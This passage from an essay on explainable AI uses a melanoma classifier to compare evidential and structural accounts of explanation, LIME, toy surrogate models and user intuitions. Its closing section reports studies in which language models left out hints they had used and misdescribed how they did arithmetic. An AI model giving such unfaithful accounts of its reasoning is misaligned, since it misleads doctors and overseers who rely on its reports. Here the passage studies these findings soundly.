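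Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, surveyed what philosophers and psychologists have written about how people explain things and drew from it five principles for explaining classifiers. An explanation should show why the model gave one answer instead of another, and it should rule out every alternative. It should have simple parts, use quantities people can easily understand, and include only the most relevant facts. Most existing methods just give every feature a score for how far it supports the model's answer.

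Their method also separates the evidence in the picture from the prior probability, which people tend to neglect. In a specialist clinic where half the moles are melanomas, the same two findings would give odds of 12 to 1 that a mole is a melanoma, or a probability of 92 per cent. A classifier trained on pictures from such a clinic might give the family doctor's patient 92 per cent too. An explanation that listed only the streaks and colours would look sound, but if it also gave the prior, the doctor could see that the prior did not suit her patients.

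When there are many possible diagnoses, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues narrow them down in stages. For example, an explanation might first give the evidence for a viral disease over a bacterial one, and then the evidence for one virus over the others. When there are thousands of features, they group related ones, such as similar symptoms or neighbouring parts of an image.

The weights are harder to interpret when findings overlap. Suppose that nine in ten moles with streaks have more than one colour, whether or not they are melanomas. Once the doctor knows about the streaks, the colours give her no further evidence, and the probability of melanoma is only 24 per cent. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues allow for this by calculating each weight in light of the findings already counted, but the weights then depend on the order of counting. If we count the streaks first, they multiply the odds by 6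 and the colours multiply them by 1. If we count the colours first, they multiply the odds by 2 and the streaks multiply them by 3. The total is the same, but the colours count as evidence only if we count them first.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners while they used a tool based on the method. Most could answer questions with it, although some struggled with the idea of a prior probability. If people who build such models find this hard, most patients probably will too.

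The computer scientist Tim Miller suggested in 2023 that decision aids should often help people evaluate hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. A doctor, for example, would choose a hypothesis, and the system would show her the evidence for and against it. She could then do the same for any others she was considering. This is close to Khalifa's procedure of comparing rival explanations, except that the machine gathers the evidence.

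Thao Le, Miller and their colleagues tested the idea in 2024, using weights of evidence. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. However, when the AI was right, they were slightly more likely to make a mistake than people who received a recommendation. The results are encouraging, but people can make better decisions without better understanding why the right answer is right.

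### Evidence about the classifier

The evidence so far has been about the mole, but the doctor may also want to know why the classifier gave 39 per cent. Suppose the dermatologists who took the training pictures usually laid a ruler beside moles that worried them, and the classifier learned to respond to rulers. If the ruler in the patient's picture raised the probability, an explanation that attributes it to the streaks is false, even though the mole has streaks and streaks are evidence of melanoma.

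An engineer could test that explanation by erasing the streaks from a picture and leaving the ruler. Suppose the probability would fall in 90 per cent of such tests if the classifier relied on streaks, but would still fall in 30 per cent if it relied on rulers, because any change to a picture can disturb the output. A fall would then favour the streak explanation by a ratio of 3, a weight of 0.48, but would not be evidence about whether the patient has cancer.

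If the doctor only has to decide whether to do this biopsy, the evidence about the mole may be all she needs. But a false belief about how the classifier works will matter when the next patient has a melanoma and there is no ruler in the picture.

### What a structural account adds

Suppose the explanation lists both weights correctly, and the classifier really does combine the findings as in the calculation. On a structural account, the doctor understands the output only if she can work out what it would have been for a different mole, such as one that was otherwise the same but had only one colour. The right answer for that mole is about 10 per cent. If she only took away the colours' contribution, she would get 24 per cent, because she would miss that having one colour is also evidence. It is true of 20 per cent of melanomas and 60 per cent of harmless moles, so it divides the odds of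 melanoma by 3. To answer what-if questions, she needs the figures for findings that her patient doesn't have as well as for those he does.

She also needs a contrast. Suppose the patient has a second mole, with several colours but no streaks, and the classifier gave it a probability of 4 per cent. If he asks why the first mole's probability was so much higher, the answer is the streaks, because the colours raised the probability for both moles. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also ask for contrasts, but between diagnoses of the same mole. Someone who wants to know how the classifier works will often learn more from a contrast between two moles.

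Finally, the explanation should contain a pattern she can reuse. A picture with one region highlighted shows her where to look on this mole. But she has learned little about the classifier if she can't look at the next patient's mole and roughly predict the output.

### A simple stand-in for one decision

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a popular way of answering what-if questions about a model that is too complicated to follow. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For a single decision, it replaces the model with a simple formula that gives similar results for similar inputs. With the picture of the mole, it would work like this:

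- Divide the picture into patches, such as the streaks, the centre of the mole and the ruler.
- Make many copies, each with a different selection of patches greyed out.
- Run every copy through the classifier and record the probabilities.
- Find the formula that best reproduces these probabilities by adding a fixed amount for each visible patch. Copies that are more like the original count for more.
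- Show the doctor the patches with the largest amounts.

The formula might start at 8 per cent and add 22 points for the streaks, 6 for the centre and 3 for the ruler, for a total of 39 per cent. The doctor can see at a glance that the streaks mattered most and estimate the result without them.

This can go wrong when patches interact. Suppose the classifier gives 39 per cent if it detects either the streaks or the ruler, and 5 per cent if it detects neither. Covering the ruler then makes no difference, because the streaks are still visible. A formula that only adds a fixed amount for each visible patch cannot represent this. If all four combinations of the two patches count equally, the best such formula adds 17 points for each patch, so the doctor would wrongly expect covering the ruler to lower the probability by 17 points.

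### Rationalisation or idealisation

Critics object that explanations like LIME's are rationalisations. A person who rationalises invents a respectable reason for something they did for another reason, and LIME similarly produces a formula that the classifier never used. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong and that nobody should use opaque models for high-stakes decisions.

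Will Fleisher replies that scientists often use idealised models to explain things, and that nobody calls the ideal gas law a rationalisation of how gases behave. Fleisher thinks LIME's formula idealises the classifier in much the same way. The formula is simpler than the classifier, indicates which features made a difference, and picks out one of the many patterns in the classifier.

This is a good answer to the claim that such explanations fail just because they are inexact. A formula that matched the classifier exactly would be about as hard to follow as the classifier itself. But the answer does not show that any particular formula is a good idealisation.

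Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a good idealisation from a deceptive one. Her example of a bad one is in the Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed the assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Unlike the falsehoods in the gas law, this one distorted something that mattered to the question.

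Sullivan wants researchers to state the purpose of an explanation, say what kind of idealisation they are using and what justifies it, test whether they have succeeded, and make sure users know its limits. For the testing she starts from Strevens's view that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference. She derives three possible tests:

- The stand-in gives the same output as the model for every input.
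- The model reaches the same decision when researchers remove the features that the stand-in treats as irrelevant.
- One of these conditions holds with a high enough probability.

In one study she cites, the best method agreed with the model about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that had run the second test. Other researchers had built models for which LIME and a related method called SHAP failed to reveal the most important feature. She concludes that these methods often fail as idealisations of the kind Strevens describes.

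The tests are not conclusive because, as Sullivan notes, a stand-in could match every output without using the same features as the model. The second test can also pass an incomplete explanation. If the classifier responds to either streaks or a ruler, an explanation that mentions only the streaks passes, because covering the ruler changes nothing. So does one that mentions only the ruler. Each identifies something sufficient for the output, but a doctor who heard only about the streaks would not learn that the classifier also responds to rulers.

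Sullivan's emphasis on purpose seems to me the most useful part of the framework. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application, and the applicant receives a list of changes that would have reversed the decision. The list leaves out her sex because she can't change it, even if it made the biggest difference. Sullivan thinks the omission is acceptable if the bank presents the list as advice, but not if the bank presents it as the reason for the refusal.

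Advice also has to be correct about the world, while an explanation of the decision only has to be correct about the model. Better lighting might lower the classifier's probability of melanoma without helping the patient.

One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several methods together, since each may reveal what another misses. An attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, though one designed for SHAP also affected LIME. Combining methods may suit an engineer checking a model, but conflicting explanations would probably confuse a patient.

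*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) reports more serious criticisms. Researchers have proved that some widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Others have proved that finding a short, faithful explanation is computationally intractable for most models of any complexity. Oh still defends the methods in science, because scientists can use them to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses empirically. A family doctor, by contrast, cannot run a study to find out whether the explanation was right, though she can test the diagnosis with a biopsy.

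### Toy models of a whole classifier

LIME's formula applies only to one picture and others like it. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* favours very simple stand-ins for the whole model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. A tree for the mole classifier might branch first on streaks, then on colours, then on the patient's age. The doctor could follow a different branch to find out what the classifier would do with a different patient. Páez argues that people need this kind of overview before they can reason about what-ifs, because methods like LIME give them only scattered correlations.

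One of his examples is a decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from a complicated model of diabetes risk. People who used the tree correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups than people who used a list of rules. The tree was less accurate than the original model, but it showed patients that lowering both their cholesterol and tobacco use could change their classification.

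Páez does not think these toy models are either of the two usual kinds of idealisation. Physicists use the first kind when the full calculation is too hard for now, and they hope to remove the simplifications later. Removing all the simplifications from a toy model of a classifier would leave the classifier itself. The second kind, Strevens's, requires the model to identify the factors that made the difference. But many toy models can be equally accurate while using different features, and Páez thinks no known truth about the classifier would show which is correct.

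Páez therefore treats toy models as tools, and judges them by whether they help people use the original model and draw correct what-if conclusions about it. This is a structural standard, and researchers can only find out whether a toy model meets it by testing it on people, which they often don't do. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated what-if explanations included a user study.

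His claim that there is no known truth to settle the matter seems too strong. If one toy model contains rulers and another doesn't, researchers can remove the rulers from some pictures and see what the classifier does. This test may not settle every disagreement, but it would settle the one that matters to the doctor.

A simple rule can be as accurate as a complex model without explaining how the model works. Jongbin Jung and colleagues devised a checklist to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. It used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, yet it did as well as a model that used 64 features. This is a good reason to replace the model with the checklist, but it does not show that the model relied on those two features.

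### What the user has to know already

A doctor might be able to predict everything the classifier will do and still be no better at recognising melanoma. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish knowing what a model will predict, knowing the right answer, and knowing when the model is wrong. They prove that an explanation computed from the model alone can improve people's knowledge of what the model will predict. But once people have seen the prediction, such an explanation cannot improve the other two kinds of knowledge unless those people have relevant beliefs about the subject, which Chen and colleagues call intuitions.

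The proof relies on the fact that such an explanation contains no information about the right answer beyond what is in the model and the input. Chen and colleagues also assume that the prediction is the best the model can make from that information. Someone with no beliefs about the subject can therefore do no better than follow the prediction. Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with sports, but not whether the model is right to do so.

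Unlike the alien, a doctor knows that rulers have nothing to do with cancer, so she has a reason to distrust the output if the explanation highlights a ruler. She can also notice if a relevant feature counts in the wrong direction, for instance if streaks lower the predicted chance of melanoma. In both cases, her medical knowledge lets her use a fact about the classifier as evidence about the diagnosis.

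In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 242 American adults guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants saw an age, a level of education, an AI's prediction and the feature that had supposedly mattered most. The researchers had made up the AI's output so that they could control how well it fitted people's beliefs. For 106 participants, they replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the real labels.

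Of the 136 participants who saw the real labels, 70 believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. When the AI predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree, or a low income for an older person who had left school early, they agreed 91 per cent of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84 per cent if it highlighted age. They accepted the opposite predictions about a quarter of the time, whichever feature the explanation highlighted. The explanation therefore had some effect on agreement, but much less than whether the prediction matched what they expected.

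The experiment measured how often people agreed with the AI, not how often they were right, and Chen and colleagues say it does not directly confirm their theorems. It does suggest a danger, since people who lack intuitions are more inclined to follow the model, and people who have them may reject a correct answer because the reason looks odd.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people to classify text. When people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they had to judge the sentiment of a text, most of the explanations added almost nothing useful to what they could work out themselves. The paper recommends testing how people do without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they are missing. By that standard, telling the doctor that a mole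 has two colours helps her little, because she can see them, but a weight showing how much this should matter would help her a good deal.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about the model's errors to its explanations. For hotel reviews, the explanation might state that the model is right 90 per cent of the time when the word "Chicago" is important to its decision. For moles, it might give the proportion of biopsies that found a melanoma when streaks had raised the probability most. Even the alien could use this evidence about how often the model is right without knowing what a streak is.

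### Reasons that a model gives for itself

The doctor could also show the picture to a large language model and ask for an assessment. Its reply might say that the streaks and colours suggest a melanoma rather than a harmless mole, and that it would have judged melanoma less likely without the streaks. This explanation contrasts two diagnoses, answers a what-if question and gives her a pattern that she can apply to the next patient. It is harder to know whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

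In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, so a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

At these rates, a model's failure to mention a hint is only weak evidence that it did not use the hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used a hint, it failed to mention the hint 75 per cent of the time. If it never mentions a hint it did not use, silence is only 1.33 times as likely when the hint played no part as when it did, which is a weight of evidence of 0.12. The colours of the mole, the weaker of the two findings, had a weight of 0.30.

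A model's account of itself can be a good explanation of something else, even when it is false about the model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Their graph of the computation showed that one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model's description is an excellent explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, but it misdescribes how the model got there. Similarly, what the language model writes about streaks may be a sound argument for a biopsy even if something else produced the model's answer. The doctor can check that argument against the picture and a textbook.

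A well-formed explanation can make this mistake harder to notice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people trust explanations too readily, so output that follows best practice for explaining AI can deceive them. They demonstrate this in a user study. Such deception can also be unintentional, and *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) attributes some of it to the limits of the methods and to people's own biases.

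*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, describes the same dilemma from the designer's side: explanations that match the model can be useless to people, and the ones people find useful may have little to do with what the model did. The study questions whether matching the model should be the main standard, and considers what people can do with an explanation in their work. That is reasonable if the explanation is meant to help a doctor think about a mole. But if she wants to know when the classifier will fail, an explanation that doesn't match it won't help her, even if it is easy to follow.

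The table lists what each account requires of an explanation of the mole classifier. The last column gives an example that would pass that row's test but fail the other account's.

| Account | What the doctor needs | How to test it | What passes this test but fails the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, about the mole | Findings that support or count against melanoma, their weights, and a prior that suits her patients | Compare the probabilities with biopsy results from similar patients | A bare probability from a classifier whose figures biopsies have borne out for years |
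| Evidential, about the classifier | Good reason to believe that the features in the explanation produced the output | Change those features, and the ones left out, and rerun the classifier | A complete printout of the classifier's weights, which is accurate but which nobody can follow |
| Structural | Answers to what-if questions, a contrast, and a pattern that applies to new moles | Ask her to predict the output for altered pictures and new patients | A story about streaks that predicts the output well only because every test picture with streaks also has a ruler |
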